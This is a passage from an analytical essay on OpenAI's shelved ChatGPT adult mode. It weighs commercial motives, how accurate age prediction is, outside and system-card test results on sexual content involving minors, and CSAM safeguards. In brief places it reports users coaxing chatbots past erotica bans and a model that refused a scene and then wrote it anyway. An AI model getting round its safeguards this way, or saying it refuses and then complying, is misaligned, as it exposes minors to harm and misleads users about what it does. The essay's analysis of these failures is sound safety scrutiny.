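Rivals were already serving this demand. Elon Musk's xAI sold a "Companions" feature for its chatbot Grok to subscribers who paid at least $30 a month. One character, Ani, stripped to lingerie. Zoltkowski, who runs a companion-chatbot company and so has an interest in the trend, writes in *How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love the Bots* that xAI opened to erotica in July 2025 and Meta followed in August. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI might be trying to keep its existing users and draw others away from specialised services such as Replika.

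The market for companion apps was small by OpenAI's standards. Quartz put its revenue at $120 million for 2025, growing at 88 percent a year. Deutsche Bank projected that OpenAI would lose $143 billion between 2024 and 2029, or about $24 billion in an average year. OpenAI disputed that figure, but even if it is far too high, the whole market's revenue would have covered only a small fraction of the losses.

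Subscriptions make a better commercial case than companion-app revenue does. ChatGPT had 50 million paying consumers in March 2026, according to Axios. If adult mode had raised that number by one percent, at $20 a month each, OpenAI would have gained another $120 million a year, equal to the revenue of all the companion apps combined. Keeping existing subscribers from leaving would have had the same effect. Qian expected erotica to bring "quick money" on these grounds, since OpenAI was earning little from subscriptions. But a gain of a few percent would not have changed the company's finances much. Some investors also saw a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web.

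Adult mode also carried risks. Cuban predicted that parents would not trust the age check and would move their children to other chatbots. The image-generation company Civitai had allowed sexual material from the start because users wanted it, and then had to deal with sexual images of children and fake pictures of celebrities. Under pressure from credit-card processors and a new American law, it blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025, and O'Brien reports that engagement fell. Civitai's problems involved images, so text-only erotica would have avoided some of them.

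In October 2025, a columnist at The Information guessed that Altman wanted a short-term increase in subscriptions, and perhaps to annoy Musk. The columnist predicted that he would drop erotica once politicians made it inconvenient. OpenAI dropped it five months later, though for several reasons.

Altman's commercial motive affects how far to trust his factual premises, because it gave him a reason to be optimistic. This matters most for his claim that OpenAI had the mental-health risks under control, which outsiders could not check in October. The motive does not make his argument wrong, any more than profiting from book sales makes booksellers wrong to campaign against censorship.

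### Does declining to write erotica police anyone?

On 23 October 2025, nine days after Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, ruled out offering erotica. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," he told a conference in Menlo Park, California. "Other companies will build that." Rogelberg (2025), in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI*, reported that he called the move towards erotic chatbots "very dangerous" and linked it to avatars. He has worried for longer about AI that imitates people, because he thinks the imitation makes AI harder to regulate and less useful to people. He did not say that adults who want erotica are doing anything wrong.

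Altman's phrase does not fit Microsoft's refusal well. Police can stop people from doing something anywhere in their territory and punish those who try. Microsoft left its customers free to go elsewhere, and Suleyman said at the time that they would be able to. A bookshop that stocks no erotica does not police its customers' morals. If OpenAI had kept its ban, adults would have lost one supplier and could still have used others.

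Users had plenty of other options. Quartz mentions a developer who expected to find about 20 companion platforms and found more than 100. People also ran their own models or persuaded chatbots to write erotica that their makers forbade. After OpenAI withdrew, the futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that smaller, more entrepreneurial companies would fill the gap.

Altman's word "elected" does not help his case much either. Nobody elected OpenAI to enforce morals, or to introduce erotica to hundreds of millions of people. The company also regularly makes moral judgments about content. It bans extreme gore for adults and by default withholds instructions for suicide to protect users from themselves. Altman could answer that these cases involve serious harm and that erotica does not. That may be right, but he would then be arguing about harm, not about whether OpenAI should be the moral police.

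Altman could make a better reply based on OpenAI's size. A bookshop's choices matter little because there are other bookshops, but 404 Media argued that OpenAI had the largest share of the chatbot market and that other companies follow what it does. If a few companies supply the tools most people use to write and look things up, and all of them decline the same requests, they can restrict adults much as a law would, without any legislature having passed one. For example, the credit-card processors that pressured Civitai had no legal power over what it published, but a website that cannot take payments has little choice but to comply.

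For many of its users, ChatGPT is also closer to a word processor than to a shop. Few people would think it reasonable for a word processor to block sex scenes, and a romance novelist who drafts the rest of her book with ChatGPT might feel the same about the train story in OpenAI's own example. Telling her to write those scenes on a companion app is a weak answer. Altman's remark about AI becoming more important in people's lives points towards this argument, though he did not develop it.

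The reply has force, but it depends on adults having few alternatives, and in 2025 and 2026 they had many. It also depends on the user wanting a text, as the novelist does. Adult mode would also have served people who wanted a partner, in a chatbot that Altman had just promised to make more human-like. Unlike a word processor, a chatbot can answer back and remember what its user said the night before. Amanda Askell, who works on the philosophical side of alignment at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said after the announcement that she was more worried about AI romance than about AI erotica, mostly because romance would make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company". OpenAI could have satisfied most of the freedom argument by allowing explicit fiction but not letting the chatbot act as a user's lover, although that boundary would have been hard to maintain in a long roleplay.

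Adults therefore had a real but fairly modest interest in adult mode, strongest among those who write. Because they could get erotica elsewhere, OpenAI could reasonably accept only a few failures in its age checks. If adults had a right to erotica from ChatGPT and could get it nowhere else, it might be acceptable for some minors to get past the checks, as it is with films.

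## Can teenagers be kept out?

The number of minors who would have reached adult mode depends mostly on OpenAI's age prediction software and on whether users would have had to pass any other check. OpenAI has published a fair amount about how the software works but very little about how often it is wrong.

### How age prediction works

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published four weeks before Altman's post, described a planned system that would send anyone it identified as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that blocks graphic sexual content. The company warned that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age" and told families that parental controls would be the most reliable safeguard in the meantime.

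The rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. According to OpenAI's announcement and its current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the process runs roughly like this:

1. A new user states an age. Anyone who admits to being under 18 gets the under-18 experience at once.
2. For other accounts, a model combines several signals: how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT over time, what general topics they discuss, and the age they gave.
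3. If the model estimates that the account may belong to a minor, OpenAI turns on the restrictions, which cover sexual and romantic roleplay among other things.
4. If the model is not confident, or has too little information, OpenAI says it defaults to "a safer experience".
5. An adult who lands in the under-18 experience by mistake can prove their age through Persona, with a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI then lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on that account.

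OpenAI's age predictions can change. The company may treat an account as an adult's for months, then move it to the under-18 experience and email the user an invitation to verify their age. A minor who is missed at first may therefore be caught later, but late detection helps less with erotica than with most things because the child may already have read it.

Some errors are unavoidable with this method because a final-year school class includes both minors and adults. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may have the same homework, keep the same hours and ask about the same university applications, so the system can't reliably tell them apart by what they type, however well it is tuned. A 13-year-old should be much easier to spot, at least if he uses ChatGPT the way most 13-year-olds do.

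### Prediction alone, or proof of age?

OpenAI's early statements did not make clear whether every adult would have to prove their age to get erotica. A news report carried by LexisNexis in January 2026 referred to mature content "for users who verify their age", suggesting that they would. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s adult mode is coming* described a feature in which software would infer users' ages before granting access.

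Simo's condition for the launch, that age prediction had to improve first, is probably the best clue. If every adult had to show Persona a face or a passport, the accuracy of the prediction would have mattered much less, since a teenager whom the software missed would still have met the Persona check. OpenAI had a strong reason to wait for better prediction only if prediction was going to let some people in by itself. (It may also have wanted two barriers instead of one, which would explain the wait less well but cannot be ruled out.)

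OpenAI explains on its current help page that the option to verify age does not appear for accounts it already identifies as 18 or older. Verification corrects the software when it wrongly treats adults as minors, but users the software has classified as adults don't have to verify their age. OpenAI could have changed this for adult mode.

OpenAI more likely planned to open adult mode to users it confidently predicted were adults, and to use Persona to check the remaining adults. Most of the alarming estimates of how many teenagers would get in hold only if this was the plan.

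Requiring proof of age from everyone would have been safer, but it has gaps too. Where Persona accepts a selfie alone, a person or software has to estimate the user's age from their face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests software that does this. Its results would be relevant to selfie checks, but not to how well OpenAI predicts age from behaviour, which doesn't use images of faces.

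A teenager could also pass the age check with an older brother's face or driving licence. OpenAI stops predicting an account's age once its user has verified, so the account would apparently still be treated as an adult's even if its later activity suggested a minor. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often this happens. Engadget reported that members of OpenAI's Expert Council told the company that underage users would almost certainly find ways into adult mode, but they made that forecast without a finished product to test.

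### The 12 percent figure

The only public error rate for age prediction comes from the Wall Street Journal's story of March 2026. As Engadget and The Decoder relay it, OpenAI's system at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults, and about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. The sum is short:

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million missed minors a week

It depends on several assumptions, including that the error rate would have been the same at launch. Engadget says the system had a 12 percent error rate "at one point" and The Decoder says "at times", so that figure could have been unusually high or typical.

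Another assumption is that the 12 percent rate applies to all 100 million minors. Those who give their true age go straight into the under-18 experience, so the software doesn't have to guess. Suppose that half of all minors tell the truth. If OpenAI measured the rate only among minors who had claimed to be adults, the software misses 6 million. If it measured the rate among all minors, the software still misses 12 million, but they all come from the half who lied, which means it misses 24 percent of that group. The second possibility is worse for OpenAI than the 12 percent figure suggests, because teenagers who lie about their age are surely the most likely to look for erotica.

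The 100 million figure is also uncertain. OpenAI can't count its underage users directly because it doesn't reliably know users' ages, which is why it needs the software. Engadget also describes the group as "teens", which includes 18- and 19-year-olds, while The Decoder refers to underage users.

A minor misclassified as an adult would not automatically have received erotica, because Altman had promised it only to people who asked. If one in ten of these minors asked (an invented share), 1.2 million would have received it under the 12 million estimate, or 600,000 under the 6 million estimate. These are weekly figures. Because predictions change, OpenAI could misclassify more minors over a year than in any one week.

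Twelve million is therefore an estimate of how many minors could have opened adult mode in a given week if age prediction were the only barrier. Nobody seems to have estimated how many would have. But even if the great majority wouldn't have, that would leave hundreds of thousands of children who would, which makes Beiermeister's reported doubt that teenagers could be kept out reasonable.

OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. In Engadget's account of the reply, OpenAI did not say the 12 percent figure was wrong, and one can object to that figure while accepting that no system is foolproof. The claim about industry standards is harder to assess because Engadget does not specify which standard OpenAI meant. A standard that is good enough for hiding gore or viral challenges may be too lax for sexual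 conversation.

### Moving the threshold

OpenAI can miss fewer minors without improving the software. A system like this normally scores each account on how likely it is to belong to a minor, and the company chooses the score at which restrictions apply. Lowering that threshold restricts more minors but also more adults.

The table below is hypothetical and doesn't describe OpenAI's system. It assumes that the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in January 2026 were 100 million minors and 700 million adults. It also assumes that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 2.5 standard deviations apart, a figure invented for this example.

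| Threshold | Missed minors | Misclassified adults |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% (20 million) | 4.9% (34 million) |
| Middling | 12% (12 million) | 9.3% (65 million) |
| Strict | 5% (5 million) | 19.6% (137 million) |
| Very strict | 1% (1 million) | 43.1% (302 million) |

Reducing the share of minors misclassified as adults from 12 percent to 5 percent catches another 7 million minors but misclassifies about 73 million more adults as minors, or roughly ten adults for each minor caught. Reducing it from 5 percent to 1 percent misclassifies about forty more adults for each additional minor caught. The ratio rises because the remaining minors look very much like adults.

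Better software would help. If the average scores for minors and adults were 3 standard deviations apart, OpenAI could miss 12 percent of minors while misclassifying only 3.4 percent of adults, about 24 million people. To miss only 1 percent of minors, it would still have to misclassify a quarter of adults.

The same numbers can also sound very different depending on how one presents them. At the middle threshold, about 98 of every 100 accounts that the software classes as adult belong to adults. An executive could honestly quote that figure, while a critic could point out that the same system classes 12 million children as adults.

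Misclassifying adults as minors is a serious problem for ChatGPT as a whole, but a much smaller one for adult mode. Adults who can't get a straight answer about a crime novel, and who then have to send a selfie to a company they have never heard of, may well leave. An adult wrongly kept out of adult mode loses one optional feature. OpenAI could have used an ordinary threshold for ordinary features and a very strict one for erotica. Hundreds of millions of adults would have failed the strict test, but only those who wanted erotica would have had any reason to verify their age.

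The best answer to the claim that teenagers could not be kept out is that OpenAI could have kept most of them out by setting a separate threshold for adult mode. But some adults who would read an explicit story will not send a photo of their face first, even if Persona deletes it within a week. OpenAI would have lost these users from a feature that it hoped would bring growth. It is not known whether OpenAI planned a separate threshold, which would be strong evidence of how seriously it took the problem.

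### What outside testers found

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's under-18 experience with a fuller version in August 2026, five months after shelving adult mode. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company promised stronger protections, more controls for parents and features to promote healthy use. As before, users are placed in the teen version if they state an age from 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18.

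The most detailed outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of media. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and late September 2026, about half before the launch and half after, and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Most of the accounts had a stated teenage age, so their results show how ChatGPT treats users OpenAI already takes for minors.

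A smaller part of the study is directly relevant to adult mode. The testers set up several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and posed as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They asked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and complained about needing their parents for lifts and permission. Eventually they told ChatGPT that they were 13.

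OpenAI never moved any of these accounts into ChatGPT for Teens. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was a minor, and even gave the correct age, but the testers saw no extra safeguards and no request to verify the user's age. The institute pointed out that parents who read such replies could easily assume the teenage protections were on.

OpenAI disputes what this shows. In *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company says it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks. It says users get added content protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

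The reply has some force. The test ran for seven days, so OpenAI might have caught the accounts in the second week. There are also decent reasons not to switch an account as soon as someone types "I am 13", since adults write fiction, quote their children and make jokes. But the testers also supplied a week of consistent behaviour, and it is hard to think what a real 13-year-old would have added except more time.

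If the testers used three such accounts (the institute says only "several") and each had an independent 12 percent chance of escaping detection, the chance that all three escaped would be 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.2 percent. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result. The delay that OpenAI describes could explain it. The software might also miss far more than 12 percent of minors who register as adults, or adults acting as children might leave different traces from real children. The accounts were also not independent, because the same organisation used them in similar ways. The test is good evidence that a child can claim to be 19 and go undetected for a week, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

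The delay alone would have been a problem for adult mode, but only if the temporary protections did not block erotica. In that case, a teenager could have opened a new account, had up to two weeks of access, and then opened another. OpenAI's promises do not make clear whether erotica would have been blocked. In September 2025 it wrote that in cases of doubt it would default to "the under-18 experience". By January 2026 the wording was "a safer experience", which better fits the weaker temporary protections it described to Fried.

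Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* also discloses industry funding and says the institute keeps full editorial control. Industry funding would more likely make a rating too kind than too harsh, so it is a weak reason to discount this one. OpenAI's other complaint, that much of the testing may have finished before parental controls were active, concerns the alerts to parents, not the 19-year-old accounts.

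### Protecting the minors OpenAI has identified

A minor can get erotica from ChatGPT if OpenAI mistakes them for an adult, or if OpenAI knows their age but fails to stop the model from writing it. The second happened in April 2025, when ChatGPT wrote graphic erotica for accounts registered to minors. Better age prediction would not have prevented this, because the failure was in the model and its filters.

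OpenAI now has a better record of restricting teenage accounts. In tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay on these accounts, both before and after the August launch. Its refusals were weaker in borderline cases. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you" but played along as the partner when a tester asked, "Are you cheating on me?" It also said it would not act out a scene with a gun, then wrote the scene. ChatGPT produced no explicit sexual material in the tests, but a teenager who worked up to it gradually might have had more success than one who asked directly.

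OpenAI publishes its own figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated 6 August, was the first to include separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI had the models respond to difficult conversations based on real use, including some in which the user tries to get round the rules. Its metric for disallowed content, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses that do not break the relevant policy, so a perfect score is 1.

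GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two new models, scored 0.984 on sexual content, or about 16 violations in every 1,000 responses. An earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 0.888 in its original version and 0.962 after an update in June.

OpenAI chose the test examples because they are hard, and it cautions against reading the results as estimates of how often violations happen in normal use. The scores therefore do not mean that 1.6 percent of teenagers who ask for erotica will get it. OpenAI also runs its disallowed-content tests on the model alone, without the product's extra filters, so the real failure rate should be lower, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

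Newer models do not always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger August model, replaced the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant but scored lower on the separate test of forbidden sexual content for users in general, at 0.914 compared with 0.970. On the under-18 test, Sol scored 0.971, slightly above the June update, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference.

OpenAI therefore has to check this protection again with each release. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) has a separate section on users under 18, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra applies the limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. But scores from different system cards are hard to compare because OpenAI changes the examples and the graders over time.

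A minor whom the software mistakes for an adult gets none of the teenage rules, however well the model handles known minors. In the ChatGPT of 2026 this matters less, because adults are not supposed to get erotica either. OpenAI wrote in August that it applies an additional filter to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users in general, so a 15-year-old whom the software takes for 30 is still covered by that filter. Adult mode would have removed it for every account that OpenAI classed as adult, and the 15-year-old would have had neither the teenage rules nor the filter. The same 12 percent error rate would therefore have become far more serious at launch.

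### What would settle the question

OpenAI could answer most of this from its own records. The most useful figures would be:

- the share of minors missed among those who claim to be adults, given separately for ages 13 to 15 and for 16 and 17
- the share of adults misclassified at the same threshold
- how long a new account goes without a prediction, and what it can do during that time
- how many minors get through Persona's check when they try

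The split by age matters because two systems could each miss 12 percent overall, with one missing mostly 17-year-olds and the other mostly 13-year-olds.

OpenAI would also have to explain how it knows users' true ages. Users who verify through Persona are mostly adults, so they are a poor sample for counting missed minors. A better test would recruit teenagers with their parents' consent, have an outside body check their ages, and let them use adult-registered accounts normally for a month. With about 1,000 teenagers, the testers could measure a 12 percent rate of mistaking them for adults to within 2 percentage points. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 percent, they would need about 300 teenagers and no misses. A second group should deliberately try to get in, since adult mode would attract determined teenagers.

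OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be an obvious place to publish such numbers.

If OpenAI relied on age prediction alone to admit users to adult mode, and the prediction system still classified about 12 percent of minors as adults, the company should not have launched, even by its own stated rule that teenagers' safety comes before freedom. If every adult had to verify their age and testers found that one minor in 1,000 got through, the objection about teenagers would have been much weaker. Up to 100,000 children would still get through if all 100 million tried, though not all of them would try.

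Between those results, Beiermeister and the executives could still have disagreed over whether to judge the errors by their rate or their total. A cinema that turned away 88 of every 100 children would satisfy most people, but if ChatGPT turned away the same share of 100 million children a week, it would still let in 12 million. Altman himself reasoned from totals when he wrote about users in fragile mental states.

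Executives could also have pointed out that teenagers can find erotica elsewhere, so OpenAI's errors would add less harm than the totals suggest. But adults can find it elsewhere too, so the feature would also have been less useful to them. The acceptable error rate then depends largely on whether an explicit conversation with a chatbot is much worse for a 15-year-old than the stories already online. Anyone who thinks it is will want a rate far below 12 percent, though someone who sees only a slight difference could reasonably accept a higher one.

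## Can a model write erotica and still refuse abuse content?

Even a perfect age check would not stop adults from asking for sexual stories about children or about rape. Whether Beiermeister's reported doubts about OpenAI's measures against child-exploitation content were justified depends on how the model and its filters handle requests from users of any age.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

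Under its ordinary rules, ChatGPT has to decline nearly all explicit sexual writing. This also gives some protection against child abuse material, because the model can refuse a sexual story about a child without working out anyone's age. Adult mode would have allowed explicit writing, and often the only difference between a permitted answer and a forbidden one would have been the characters' ages or consent.

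Suppose the general ban on erotica stops 95 percent of sexual stories about children, and a separate safeguard aimed at such stories also stops 95 percent. If the two fail independently, 1 in 400 of the stories gets through (0.05 × 0.05). Without the general ban, 1 in 20 gets through, which is twenty times as many. These figures are invented, and real safeguards tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so the true increase would probably be smaller. But adult mode could still have made abuse content more common, even if OpenAI had not weakened any safeguard specifically against it.

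The specific safeguard is also hard to apply to text, because characters have only the ages their writers give them, and a lot of fiction doesn't mention age. A "student" could be 15 or 25. In a role-play, the model has no finished text to judge, so it has to keep track of the characters over a long exchange, and a late detail can change the meaning of what came before.

People also have good reasons to write about abuse. A novelist may write about a character who was abused as a child, and a survivor may want help with a memoir. A filter based on the subject alone will block both.

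*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) found that ChatGPT made both kinds of error on child accounts. It let through a little borderline sexual material that avoided explicit terms, and it blocked harmless questions about anatomy homework. The overblocking was worst when a clearly educational prompt contained a word associated with a forbidden category. Child accounts have stricter rules than adult mode would have had, so the error rates don't carry over, but adult mode would have faced the same difficulty in judging meaning from wording.

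### The reported training difficulty

OpenAI's engineers found it harder than they expected to get the models to write explicit material reliably, The Next Web reported in March 2026, citing the Financial Times. The company had built these models to avoid sexual content. When the engineers trained them on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out.

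A model trained on a large collection of sexual writing probably learns whatever is in the collection. Engineers can remove the worst texts before training, but to find them they need a good classifier, and building one raises the same problem of telling permitted erotica from forbidden material.

The account does not mention sexual content about children, but The Wall Street Journal's does. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of non-consensual sex or child sexual abuse. The two newspapers reported much the same difficulty within weeks of each other, though neither summary gives a failure rate.

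It is also unclear whether the models produced the forbidden scenes unprompted or only when testers asked for them. A model that sometimes adds such material to an ordinary story would be much worse, because OpenAI could not solve the problem by screening requests and would have to check everything the model wrote.

On this evidence, Beiermeister was probably right about the state of the safeguards in early 2026. OpenAI had reason to play down the difficulty, yet a spokesperson told VentureBeat in March that the company was still working out "how to maximize user freedom while maintaining our high safety bar". Its newly released model, GPT-5.3 Instant, did not support adult content.

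### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI's system cards also report scores for sexual content involving minors. These scores use the same scale as the under-18 tests and, like them, come from deliberately difficult conversations.

GPT-5's scores for handling prohibited sexual content improved shortly before Altman announced adult mode. OpenAI reported that the score for sexual content involving minors rose from 0.906 for the August 2025 version to 0.959 for the 3 October version, while the score for exploitative sexual content rose from 0.785 to 0.910.

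On 11 December, the day Simo forecast a launch in early 2026, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Instant generally refused fewer requests for sexualised text than before. OpenAI said its testing suggested that this did not affect content involving minors, and that it had added safeguards outside the model to counter the change.

The scores in the same document only partly support that assurance. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.935 on sexual content involving minors, down from 0.957 for GPT-5.1 Instant, so failures rose from about 4 to about 6.5 per 100 hard conversations. Chance could explain that gap if OpenAI used fewer than about 800 conversations per model, and the company cautions that the results vary somewhat. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, improved from 0.935 to 0.970.

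A longer decline appears in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, in which OpenAI compared four models on one set of tests:

| Model | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.932 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.940 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.857 | 0.845 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.806 | 0.810 |

(GPT-5.1 Instant has a different score here than in the December card, which is why only scores from the same card are worth comparing.)

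On the hard conversations involving minors, failures rose from about 8 in 100 to 19 in 100. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, which would be statistically significant even with only about 70 conversations per model. The scores in the two columns also fall together from GPT-5.2 onwards, as one would expect if a model that becomes looser about sex in general also becomes looser about sex involving children.

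Four models is a small sample, though, and other things changed between them. GPT-5.5 Instant also scored worst of the four on hate and gore, so OpenAI may have made the model more permissive in general. As with the under-18 tests, the scores leave out ChatGPT's extra filters. OpenAI seems to have fixed at least part of the problem, because the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.970 on forbidden sexual content.

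None of these scores measures adult mode, because OpenAI still prohibited erotica for everyone when it ran the tests. The metric also does not count needless refusals as failures, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing every request, which would defeat the purpose of adult mode.

### OpenAI's measures against CSAM

Two weeks before Altman's announcement, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) described the company's defences. OpenAI bans users from sexualising anyone under 18, including in role-play. It removes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from its training data and trains its models to refuse requests for it. Classifiers flag suspected attempts, which trained staff review. The company bans accounts involved in CSAM and reports uploads and requests to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that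 collects such reports.

OpenAI also wrote that it had seen users try to coax ChatGPT into sexual role-play and stories about minors. They were already doing this when the model was supposed to decline nearly all erotica.

Several of the tools OpenAI named check files. Hash matching compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn looks for new ones. OpenAI (2025) said in October that its classifiers also assess text in real time, but it does not appear to have published their error rates.

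OpenAI says the law makes testing harder, because probing a model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States. This would probably have been a smaller obstacle for adult mode than for an image generator. When OpenAI later sought federal legal protection for such testing, it asked for protection for "image-based" work, and its system cards show that it already tests written responses.

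That request is part of the Child Safety Blueprint, which OpenAI published in April 2026, about two weeks after news broke that it had shelved adult mode. The blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), recommends that states outlaw AI-generated CSAM and attempts to make it, and that companies send more useful reports to NCMEC. It also recommends that AI systems detect repeated attempts to get around safeguards, refuse forbidden requests, and slow down or escalate suspicious users, with people reviewing the most serious cases.

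These measures are sensible, but most were not new to OpenAI, and the company set no target for how often a safeguard may fail. Two state attorneys general who welcomed the blueprint wrote in its foreword that a voluntary framework depends on "the specificity of its commitments". Josh Golin, who runs the campaign group Fairplay, was harsher in its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), accusing Altman of offering "only half-measures" to quiet public anger.

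On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material, which outside organisations can use free of charge once OpenAI has vetted them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because if the new tool flags 52 images where the old one flagged 100, and both catch the same abusive ones, the share of correct flags nearly doubles.

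The improvement saves reviewers time and spares innocent users, but it does not reduce the number of abusive images the tool misses. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the main detection signal caught about 61 percent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 85 to 90 percent for the other racial groups reported. They praised OpenAI for publishing the figures, which makers of similar classifiers have not done.

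An image classifier would have had only a small role in adult mode because it cannot detect abuse in a story that ChatGPT has written. It could have caught a user who uploaded an abusive picture during a role-play, which OpenAI says some people have tried.

The warnings OpenAI added to ChatGPT on the same day are more relevant. They appear when a user asks for material that sexualises children, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). OpenAI removes the conversation, suspends the user's access for 24 hours and directs them to specialist help. Repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities.

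A one-day suspension would suit a feature in which permitted and prohibited content are hard to tell apart. If users had a million explicit conversations a day and sought sexual content about children in 1,000 of them, a detector that caught 95 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would catch 950, miss 50 and flag almost 10,000 innocent conversations. OpenAI could hardly ban every flagged user immediately, but it could interrupt them and have staff review the worst cases. That would not address the 50 conversations missed each day, and the warnings did not exist when Beiermeister objected.

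### The comparison with Grok

In the months before OpenAI shelved adult mode, people used xAI's Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, as Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* notes. xAI was one of the rivals already offering sexual content to adults, so the episode gave OpenAI's critics a recent example of a mainstream chatbot producing sexual images of children.

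The comparison with Grok supports Beiermeister's doubt only in a general way. Grok altered photographs of identifiable people, and those pictures could then circulate. Adult mode would have produced text, so it could not have undressed anyone in a photograph, although users could still have asked for stories about real children. Grok's failure also does not show that allowing erotica was the cause, because a company can release an image editor with poor safeguards whatever its policy on written sex scenes.

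### How to test Beiermeister's doubt

OpenAI could have made the boundary easier to enforce by telling the model to write explicit scenes only when every character was clearly a consenting adult. This would have ruled out some legitimate erotica and irritated some novelists, but the loss would have been modest because adults could get erotica elsewhere. If a model with these rules had passed a demanding test, Beiermeister's objection would have been much weaker.

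The test would have to use the complete product, with its filters on, and include long role-plays as well as single requests. Specialists could write pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether a character is an adult, then count how often the system wrote the forbidden version and how often it refused the permitted one. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system writes the forbidden version in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts, they would need about 3,000 independent attempts in which it never did.

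Testers should run the same forbidden requests on adult mode and ordinary ChatGPT. If adult mode failed to refuse them no more often, Beiermeister would have been wrong to think that it added to the danger, assuming that was her argument, though OpenAI's protections could still have been too weak in both. If it failed several times as often, she would have been right to oppose the launch on this ground alone, since OpenAI's rules forbid its models from ever helping to create CSAM. OpenAI probably has at least some of these results from early 2026, when its engineers were trying to filter out the forbidden scenes, but it has not published them.

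## Does erotic conversation deepen emotional dependence?

An adult who passes every age check and asks only for lawful erotica could still become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, relying on it for closeness or comfort in a way that damages their life or relationships. OpenAI's advisers thought adult mode would encourage this dependence.

### The Expert Council's warning

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, hours before Altman's post about erotica. Its eight members came from fields such as psychology, psychiatry, child development and human-computer interaction, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. OpenAI said in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that the members would give advice, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. They could not veto OpenAI's decisions, for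 which the company said it remained responsible.

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that every member of the council objected when OpenAI briefed it on adult mode's progress in January 2026. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member cited ChatGPT users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch* makes this warning conditional on OpenAI making no major updates to ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead anyway.

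The unanimity is striking because at least one member had seen some good in chatbot companionship. Munmun De Choudhury, who studies technology and mental health at Georgia Tech, said around the time of the council's launch that for people without human connection, a one-sided bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all" (*OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*). If she was at the January meeting, she apparently saw erotica in ChatGPT differently.

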